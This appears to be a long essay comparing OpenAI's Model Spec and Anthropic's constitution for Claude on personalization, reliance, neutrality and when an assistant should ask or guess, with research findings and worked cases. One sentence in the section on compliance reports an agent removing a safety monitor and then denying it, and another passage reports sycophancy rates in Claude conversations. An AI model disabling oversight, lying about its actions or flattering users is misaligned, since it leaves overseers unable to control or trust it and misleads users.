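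OpenAI went beyond defaults in October 2025 when, according to its release notes, it added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties". The section discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, even if they see it as a companion. Because the rule was at root level, even a lonely user who sincerely asked GPT to be their only friend could not waive it. In December 2025, OpenAI also added separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, with stricter limits on role play and dangerous activities. These principles apply one standard to the whole age group, so some teenagers get less freedom than they could handle, but age is at least a better guide than region or vocabulary to what a user needs protection from.

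In October 2026, OpenAI moved the principle that GPT should control the side effects of its actions from root level to user level, so users can now override it. Mowshowitz was sorry to see this change, although according to an AI model he consulted, it made no practical difference.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. It contains a few firm rules but mostly describes the character Anthropic hopes Claude will have, with the reasons for it. Mowshowitz sees this as the main contrast with OpenAI, whose document consists of principles and rules of action. He thinks the October revision increased the contrast.

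Anthropic asks Claude to look beyond the wording of a request and consider the person's immediate wishes, their deeper goals, the unstated standards an answer should meet, their right to make their own decisions, and their wellbeing. The unstated standards include many matters of taste and convention. For example, a programmer who asks Claude to fix some code presumably wants it kept in the same language, though few would think to say so.

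Wellbeing includes the user's long-term flourishing as well as what they want now. To keep this from becoming paternalism, Anthropic refers Claude to what people have long understood about being good for someone. It counts flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as harmful, moralizing and paternalism as disrespectful, and honesty and support for a person's growth as signs of real care. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it is good for them and not out of compulsion. Claude also shouldn't tell white lies, such as praising a poor draft to be nice.

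Anthropic's rule on reliance is more specific than anything in the published summaries of OpenAI's default on agency. Anthropic accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can simply supply it. This changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't good for them. Dana's request in January to learn would therefore still count in March. Claude could give her the corrected paragraph, but it would have a reason to mention her request later. When people rely on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants it to give that support while showing that it cares about their having other sources too.

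Anthropic wants Claude to support pluralism by acting in ways that people with very different outlooks could reasonably accept. Claude should help people on their own terms, take objections seriously, and be wary of making the world more uniform. On political and other divisive questions, it should behave somewhat like a mediator or a civil servant. By default, it should give balanced information in neutral words, make the best case for a position when asked, and not volunteer its own opinion.

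Anthropic limits this reticence to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear, such as the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if the answer is unwelcome. This distinction separates Chidi's row from Eli's, but it doesn't help with disagreements like the one in Shweder's interviews, which rested partly on beliefs that nobody can check.

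### The two documents compared

| Kind of difference | OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2026) | Claude's constitution (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | Style follows the user's preferences, stated or inferred | Claude meets unstated standards, and users can ask for bluntness or crude language |
| Social norm | Following relevant social and professional norms is a default | Claude respects existing institutions and ways of life, without a separate default on manners |
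| Value | Objective unless someone explicitly asks for a perspective | Balanced, and reticent about its own opinions on contested questions |
| Skill | Strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act is a default | Reliance is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection |
| Factual belief | Inferred wishes don't change objectivity | Claude states clear evidence plainly |

The companies agree most about taste and factual belief, where the simple hypothesis also works best. Both would let Ana have her short sentences and would tell Eli what the law is. In its August 2026 update, OpenAI clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises, like the one in Eli's request.

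GPT and Claude would probably both write Chidi's message. Under OpenAI's rules, GPT would also mention that he might regret it. Anthropic's rules let a user ask for blunt feedback on his own work, but Chidi wants a message that is blunt towards a colleague, so Claude would also have to weigh the colleague's interests. Anthropic's constitution gives considerations for this, but no ranking that would settle it.

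The two companies' documents differ more in how predictable they make a model's answers. With OpenAI's ranked rules, a developer can work out in advance that an inferred political preference won't change GPT's objectivity. Anthropic's description of character gives less certainty but may work better in cases no rule covers. It also makes failures harder to prove, because it is harder to show that a model lacked good judgment than that it broke a rule.

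### Examples that are too easy

Mowshowitz's main criticism of the revised Spec is that many of its new examples have "overdetermined answers". In each, several considerations support the same answer, so neither a reader nor a model learns which should take priority when they conflict.

The examples about context illustrate the problem. Changed bank details on an invoice are a common sign of fraud, and hardly anyone would defend paying without asking. The pregnant woman's privacy is nearly as clear, because her colleagues don't need to know. A harder case would be if she asked for a message declining a work trip in her eighth month, without saying what reason to give. Leaving out the pregnancy would protect her privacy but might make her look unreliable, while mentioning it would make the message more convincing but couldn't be undone. GPT should probably ask her, and an example like this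 would teach a model when a question is worth the interruption.

Easy examples still have some use, because models fail easy cases. BenchPreS, for example, found models putting jokes and nicknames in formal letters. But a document made up mainly of easy examples leaves the hard decisions to whoever trains the model. Even so, Mowshowitz thinks the old version of the Spec was solid and the new one is much like it.

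### Whose idea of neutrality

An essay in *Lawfare*, an American publication on law and national security, raises a different objection, that Claude's constitution depends on Western liberal assumptions. Anthropic asks Claude to be fair to people with many outlooks, but the ideas that people should decide for themselves and that a helper should keep its opinions to itself both belong to one of those outlooks. The objection also applies to OpenAI, because it wants its model to strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves.

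Suppose a young man whose parents expect to choose his career asks an assistant which of two degrees to take. If the assistant helps him work out what he himself wants, it treats the choice as his, while his family may see it as one they should make together. Turiel's colleagues would put career choice in the personal domain, but people disagree about how large that domain is.

A good reply is that an assistant that deferred to the family would impose the family's view on a son who wanted to escape it, and he would have no way to object. If the assistant starts from what he says, he can still tell it that his parents' wishes come first. A liberal default therefore leaves more room for other outlooks than most alternatives do. It still isn't neutral, because people who are repeatedly asked what they want for themselves may come to think that this is the right question.

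The objection also raises the issue of who writes the rules, since both documents come from American companies. OpenAI has made some changes based on public comments, through a process it calls Collective Alignment, and Constantin reports that it has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it struck in October. But the company decides which comments to act on, so commenting gives the public much less control than voting would. Collective Constitutional AI let people vote on the principles, but only Americans took part, so it wouldn't have met this objection either.

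### Whether the models comply

Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, not how the models actually behave. OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and that it is trying new training methods. Constantin adds that, a week before the revision, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

In March, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released the first full version of OpenAI's Model Spec Evals, a set of tests of how well models follow the Spec. That version predates the October revision, so it could not have tested the rules on context, social norms and agency as OpenAI now states them.

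In a study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in May 2026, Anthropic found that Claude behaved sycophantically in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic described these as exceptions to the general pattern. The figure for relationships is worrying because a second person will often live with the result. The figure for spirituality is harder to interpret. If a believer asks what a dream means within their own faith, pluralism may require an answer from within that faith, but an assessor could still mark that answer as sycophantic.

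Companies can also change a model's behaviour without changing the rules. On the day OpenAI published the revised Spec, it released an update to make GPT-6 more concise and less flattering. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the update went to people on the free and cheapest plans and to those who weren't signed in, while the main GPT-6 model on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans didn't change. Two people who asked "Was I wrong?" that afternoon could therefore get different amounts of flattery under the same published rules, depending on their plan.

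## Mixed and uncertain cases, worked through

The companies' published rules leave many hard cases to the assistant's judgment. The five questions below are meant to guide that judgment. They combine the psychology, the experiments and the company rules, but nobody has tested the combination as a whole.

1. How does the user hold the attitude? A liking can give way when it is inconvenient, but a conviction usually shouldn't have to.
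2. Who bears the cost if the assistant adapts? If it is mainly the user, the assistant should lean towards adapting. If it is somebody else, that person's expectations and interests count too.
3. Did the user state the preference, or did the assistant infer it? An explicit request can change an answer's point of view, while an inferred wish should change only its style. Neither can change the facts.
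4. Does the user accept a standard of improvement? If so, the assistant can teach or challenge them. If not, it can offer once and then do the task.
5. Can the user undo the choice? A draft is easy to change, but a sent message isn't, so the assistant needs to be surer before it sends one.

When the answers conflict, the assistant should usually decide based on who would be harmed, because users can waive their own protection but not someone else's.

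### When to guess and when to ask

An assistant is often unsure of the answers and must choose between guessing and asking. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a program called LookOut that faced this choice. LookOut read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. If the probability was low, it did nothing. If the probability was in between, it asked the user, and if it was high, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. The cut-off points depended on how good or bad each outcome would be for the user.

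The same method works for tone. Suppose a user who likes blunt messages wants one for a new supplier. The assistant doesn't know whether the bluntness is a private taste, which the supplier won't mind, or breaks a norm the supplier cares about. The costs here are invented for illustration. A blunt message that breaks the supplier's norm costs 6. A polite message costs 1 if bluntness would have been fine, because the user has to ask for a change. Asking costs 0.5. If p is the probability of a private taste, the expected costs are

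adapt (write bluntly) = 6 × (1 − p)
standardize (write politely) = 1 × p
ask = 0.5

Standardizing (writing politely) has the lowest expected loss when p is below 50%. Adapting (writing bluntly) has the lowest when 6 × (1 − p) is less than 0.5, which means p is above about 92%. In between, the assistant should ask. At 80%, for instance, the expected loss is 1.2 for writing bluntly, 0.8 for writing politely and 0.5 for asking, so the assistant should check first even though it is fairly confident the supplier won't mind.

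The range in which asking makes sense shrinks as questions become more of a nuisance.

| Cost of asking | Standardize | Ask | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Below 10% | 10–98% | Above 98% |
| 0.5 | Below 50% | 50–92% | Above 92% |
| 0.8 | Below 80% | 80–87% | Above 87% |
| 0.9 | Below 86% | Never | Above 86% |

For Dana, ten minutes before her deadline, a question might well cost 0.9, and the assistant should simply choose.

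These figures assume that the user knows the answer, but a user who has never met the supplier is also guessing. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on changing preferences, accounts for this by modeling a question as an action that carries a fixed penalty and may get a wrong reply. If one reply in ten is wrong, asking the user about the supplier is worthwhile only between about 73% and 89%.

Researchers have applied this reasoning to language models. In *Value of Information* (2026), the model generates possible replies to a question and estimates how much better it could do with them. It asks the question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses much the same rule.

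An assistant can often avoid the question. When LookOut couldn't determine which day a meeting was for, it showed the whole week, because Horvitz preferred a program to do less and get it right. The assistant could write the polite message and offer a blunter one. If that offer cut the loss from being needlessly polite from 1 to 0.3, asking would never be worthwhile. The assistant should then start with the blunt version only if p were above 95%. This works for drafts but not for an agent that sends the message itself.

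### Whether models ask well

Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Reasoning*, tested whether models can find out what a new user wants. They took problems from ten collections, including mathematics, medicine and social situations, and gave each simulated user a few hidden preferences about the explanation, such as plain language or reassurance. Each of 21 models could ask up to five questions before it answered. The researchers compared the result with the same model's answers when it knew nothing about the user and when it had the full list of preferences:

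score = 100 × (fit after asking − fit with no information) / (fit with full information − fit with no information)

A negative score means the model would have done better to give its generic answer. Scores were negative in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and collection (29%), and the best combination scored only 40. The models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average. Models that asked more tended to do better, but forcing them to ask more made results worse in mathematics and science. Personalizing also reduced the share of correct solutions from 65.2% to 60.1%. Most of this loss occurred even when models had the users' preferences from the start, so it came mainly from trying to satisfy those preferences.

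Several of the same researchers tried a better way to choose questions. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns which preferences tend to go together. If a user rejects a conversational tone, for example, the system asks next about formal definitions and guesses the rest of the profile. The table shows how much of the possible improvement over a generic answer each method achieved on four collections.

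| Method | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|
| Small model told to ask informative questions | 18–31% |
| Average preferences of other users, no questions | 72–82% |
| Five questions chosen from learned patterns | 77–87% |

On each collection, five well-chosen questions improved on a default based on other users by only four to six percentage points. Few people would think that gain worth five interruptions. A developer may therefore help new users more by improving the default than by teaching the assistant to interview them, although people with unusual preferences gain most from a question, and the average doesn't show this.

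*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) also found that most of the benefit comes from a few questions. Limiting eight models to between one and three questions in simulated customer service reduced the demands on users' attention by 36–73%, while the models kept 86–94% of their score on the tasks. The paper counts a question as valuable if its answer isn't in the conversation, the assistant can't look it up, the task requires it and the user can supply it. Asking Ben how his colleague signs emails meets these criteria, unless the assistant has access to his inbox. For the same demand on attention, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much from their questions as any other model tested.

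Other models rarely ask for clarification, or don't use the reply. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognized ambiguous questions but rarely asked about them. The Claude models asked most often, but at most about 5% of the time. In *FinInteract* (2026), a test with ambiguous financial questions, being able to ask questions helped only two of twelve models. GPT-4o asked almost five questions on average and nearly always addressed the right ambiguity, but usually failed to commit to an answer.

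All these tests measured the quality of the model's answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, studied how answering an assistant's questions affects the user. They had 180 people use an assistant to make decisions, such as which smart lock to buy or how to plan a trip, that came with a list of firm requirements. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of the three plans each person received broke a requirement. For example, one plan let the user install the lock themselves, as they wanted, but had it arrive a week after the deadline.

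People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a plan, while those who hadn't spent 81 seconds. They accepted 52% of the flawed plans unchanged, compared with 39% for the other group, and also accepted more of the correct plans. They were more likely to accept a flawed plan when the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it was in another part (43%). Being asked seems to have made people feel understood and check less. This is another drawback of asking, especially when the user is the only person who could catch a mistake.

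### A vegetarian who hasn't said why

OpenAI gives "I'm vegetarian" as an example of the "personal preferences or constraints" that ChatGPT's memory should follow, but doesn't say whether it is a preference or a constraint. Suppose an agent with this note is ordering lunch, and the vegetable soup contains chicken stock.

How strictly someone keeps to a vegetarian diet doesn't reveal their reason for it. In *Motivations matter*, moral and health vegetarians kept to their diets about equally well, and the health vegetarians were the more inflexible eaters. In *An Important Part of Who I am*, about 47% of vegetarians mentioned that ethics or morality helped them keep to the diet, and one described feeling "very guilty and disgusted" after eating meat. The agent should therefore treat the diet as binding and order something else. If the user is vegetarian out of conviction, the soup would violate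 that conviction and nobody could undo it, while a different lunch is a minor inconvenience. But the agent shouldn't assume the user also avoids leather when shopping for boots. It can show both leather and synthetic ones, clearly labelled.

An agent that orders food every week has good reason to ask instead, provided it asks what the user avoids ("Is meat stock all right?") and not why. One question could settle hundreds of lunches, and a penalty of 0.5 for asking, spread over 100 orders, is only 0.005 per order. Asking what the user avoids gets a more useful answer for ordering, and the user doesn't have to justify a diet to a machine. The agent should still be ready to ask again, since a user's tastes can become convictions.

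### A beginner who wants only praise

A man shows the assistant the first poem he has ever written and asks to hear only what is good about it. His request is explicit, and he hasn't said he wants to improve. He is the one who loses out if he misses useful criticism, and he can ask for it later. The assistant should point out what works, such as a particular image, without adding criticism.

The assistant shouldn't call the poem brilliant if it isn't, because that would give the user a false belief about his work. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the February 2025 version's rules against lying and sycophancy as user-level, so an explicit request could in principle override them, but asking for only praise isn't a request for false praise.

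The assistant should also leave this request out of its memory. In *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for irrelevant, repetitive and sycophantic personalization, models with memory systems scored 26–61% lower than the same models without them. A note that this user likes praise could lead the assistant to judge his business plan too kindly next month.

True compliments can still mislead. A beginner may assume that the rhymes are fine because nobody mentioned them, and the security guard in Guangdong spent months without an honest reader. The assistant can largely prevent this by saying once that it has left out criticism, as the user asked. If he then mentions that he is about to pay a company to publish the poems, it should tell him what it thinks of them before he spends the money.

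### A student who wants the essay written

A student pastes in an essay question and asks for 1,500 words by tonight. The student hasn't asked to learn anything and may find a writing lesson as unwelcome as Dana would before a deadline. But a teacher treats an essay as evidence of what the student can do, while Dana's readers want a clear report, whoever writes it. Classmates and future employers also rely on the grade, so the student can't waive the rule against submitting someone else's work, because it protects those people too.

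If the course requires students' own work, the assistant should decline to write an essay for submission and offer to discuss the argument or comment on a draft. The mathematics experiment in Turkey suggests that the student would also learn less from a finished answer. If the student is an adult, the assistant should warn them of this but shouldn't refuse because of it. If the teacher allows AI drafts, or the essay is for a blog, the assistant should write it.

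The assistant may have to ask which of these applies, and a student who wants the essay has an obvious reason to give the convenient answer. This supports writing the essay without asking. If help depended on the answer, only honest students would lose it, while the others would lie or use a different program. A student with a night job and a compulsory course may also be right that sleep matters more than this essay, and schools can protect their grades with supervised exams.

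These are good reasons not to interrogate everyone who wants an essay. They are much weaker when a student has already said that the work is for a grade and must be their own, because the assistant no longer has to guess.

### A dialect speaker applying for a job

A woman who writes in African American English asks an assistant to make her job application sound professional. She has said what she wants, and if the assistant guesses wrong, she could miss out on a job that she can't apply for twice.

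The norm she faces is partly a prejudice, and language models reproduce it. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models disadvantaged speakers of African American English relative to speakers of standard American English, and did so more when the prompt named the dialect. The paper infers that equally qualified speakers of African American English could get fewer interviews. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models on texts with the same meaning. The models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives relevant to housing. Standard Nigerian English, which has prestige in Nigeria, showed the reverse in some contexts, so the penalty seems to depend on a variety's prestige and not only on who speaks it.

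A norm that always burdens the same group isn't a convention in Lewis's sense, so the assistant should explain it and let her decide. Since she asked for a professional version, it should write one in standard English but keep her examples and her way of telling them. It should mark the changes that affect only dialect so that she can reverse them. Explicit instructions can help models do this. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains*, telling models to preserve the features of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English cut the removal of those features by 29% without loss of meaning. The assistant doesn't need to guess her race, which partly avoids the problem of having to choose between stereotyped and generic answers. If she had asked only for a spelling check, it should have corrected her spelling and left her grammar alone.

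Keeping the dialect in a professional version of the application would make the applicant risk her income for a reform she hasn't volunteered for. Some people would still want the assistant to keep it, because each application it standardizes makes the others stand out more, and an assistant with hundreds of millions of users could entrench the prejudice. They may well be right about that effect, but developers and employers are in a better position to act, for example by running the same application through their systems in several dialects and comparing the results.

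### News from one political side

A user asks for a summary of the week's news every Monday, written from their own political side's perspective. OpenAI's rules let users explicitly request a perspective, just as people are free to buy a partisan newspaper, and the user can cancel the summary at any time. The assistant should therefore write it with that side's priorities and arguments, and say that it is doing so. If a story popular on that side is false, the assistant should say that in the summary too. When the same user later asks what a new tax will cost them, the assistant should answer as it would for anyone else.

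This may seem to conflict with OpenAI's efforts to reduce political bias. The press article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* reports that the company checks its models for one-sided coverage of contested topics and for amplifying users' emotional political language. The two are compatible if the checks cover only conversations in which nobody has asked for one side of an issue.

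A critic could still say that the assistant should always include the other side, because true stories can together leave a false impression. Someone who reads fifty accurate reports of crimes by immigrants, and none of crimes by anyone else, may badly misjudge who commits crime. They may then vote on that belief, and so harm other people. The assistant can partly meet this objection by giving overall crime rates alongside such reports, since accuracy calls for them. A compulsory section of opposing views goes beyond accuracy, and a user who doesn't want it can skip it or switch to a less careful source. It seems better to offer the section when the user sets up the summary, and to accept a refusal.

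### Where the scheme breaks

The five questions are written as if a request contained one difference, but the job application contains at least four. The applicant may like her way of telling a story, value the dialect as part of who she is, misspell a few words and face a norm she thinks unfair. An assistant can sometimes handle these separately, for instance by correcting the spelling and keeping the story. But a sentence can't be in two dialects at once, so the assistant has to put one consideration ahead of another. Giving priority to the person who would bear any harm is a reasonable rule in such conflicts, but it doesn't follow from the evidence.

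Models also have trouble applying a preference in one situation and setting it aside in another, even when the right answer is fairly clear. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests models on 1,227 pairs of situations with the same stored preference and request. The preference should guide the answer in only one situation of each pair. Eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, answered both situations suitably in only 4–18% of pairs. In 71–92% of pairs, they used the preference both times.

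The models did better when choosing among four ready-made replies, getting 24–66% of pairs right. In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee had just enough credit for coffee from an urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the reply that recommended the urn, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip it and visit another shop later. Lu and colleagues left out answers that covered both possibilities without choosing, though real users might have found some of them helpful. The results still suggest that a model can recognize a suitable answer but fail to write one.

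Better models wouldn't solve the remaining problem, which is that sorting differences between users requires value judgments. Someone who classes a vegetarian's diet as a preference is taking a position on whether we owe anything to animals. Someone who calls a choice of news private assumes that its effect on other voters matters little.

The numbers in the calculation have the same weakness. The user might rate the harm of annoying the supplier at 2 instead of 6, and the assistant should then write bluntly whenever p is above 75%. The supplier might rate it at 12, which would raise the threshold to about 96%. The assistant can use decision theory to calculate the threshold for each number, but not to decide whose number to use.

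An assistant can at least tell users how it has classified a difference. When it opens Ben's message with a title and family name, it can add that it based the greeting on what his colleague expects. Ben can then object to the classification as well as the wording. His colleague might have classified the greeting differently, but does not see the note.
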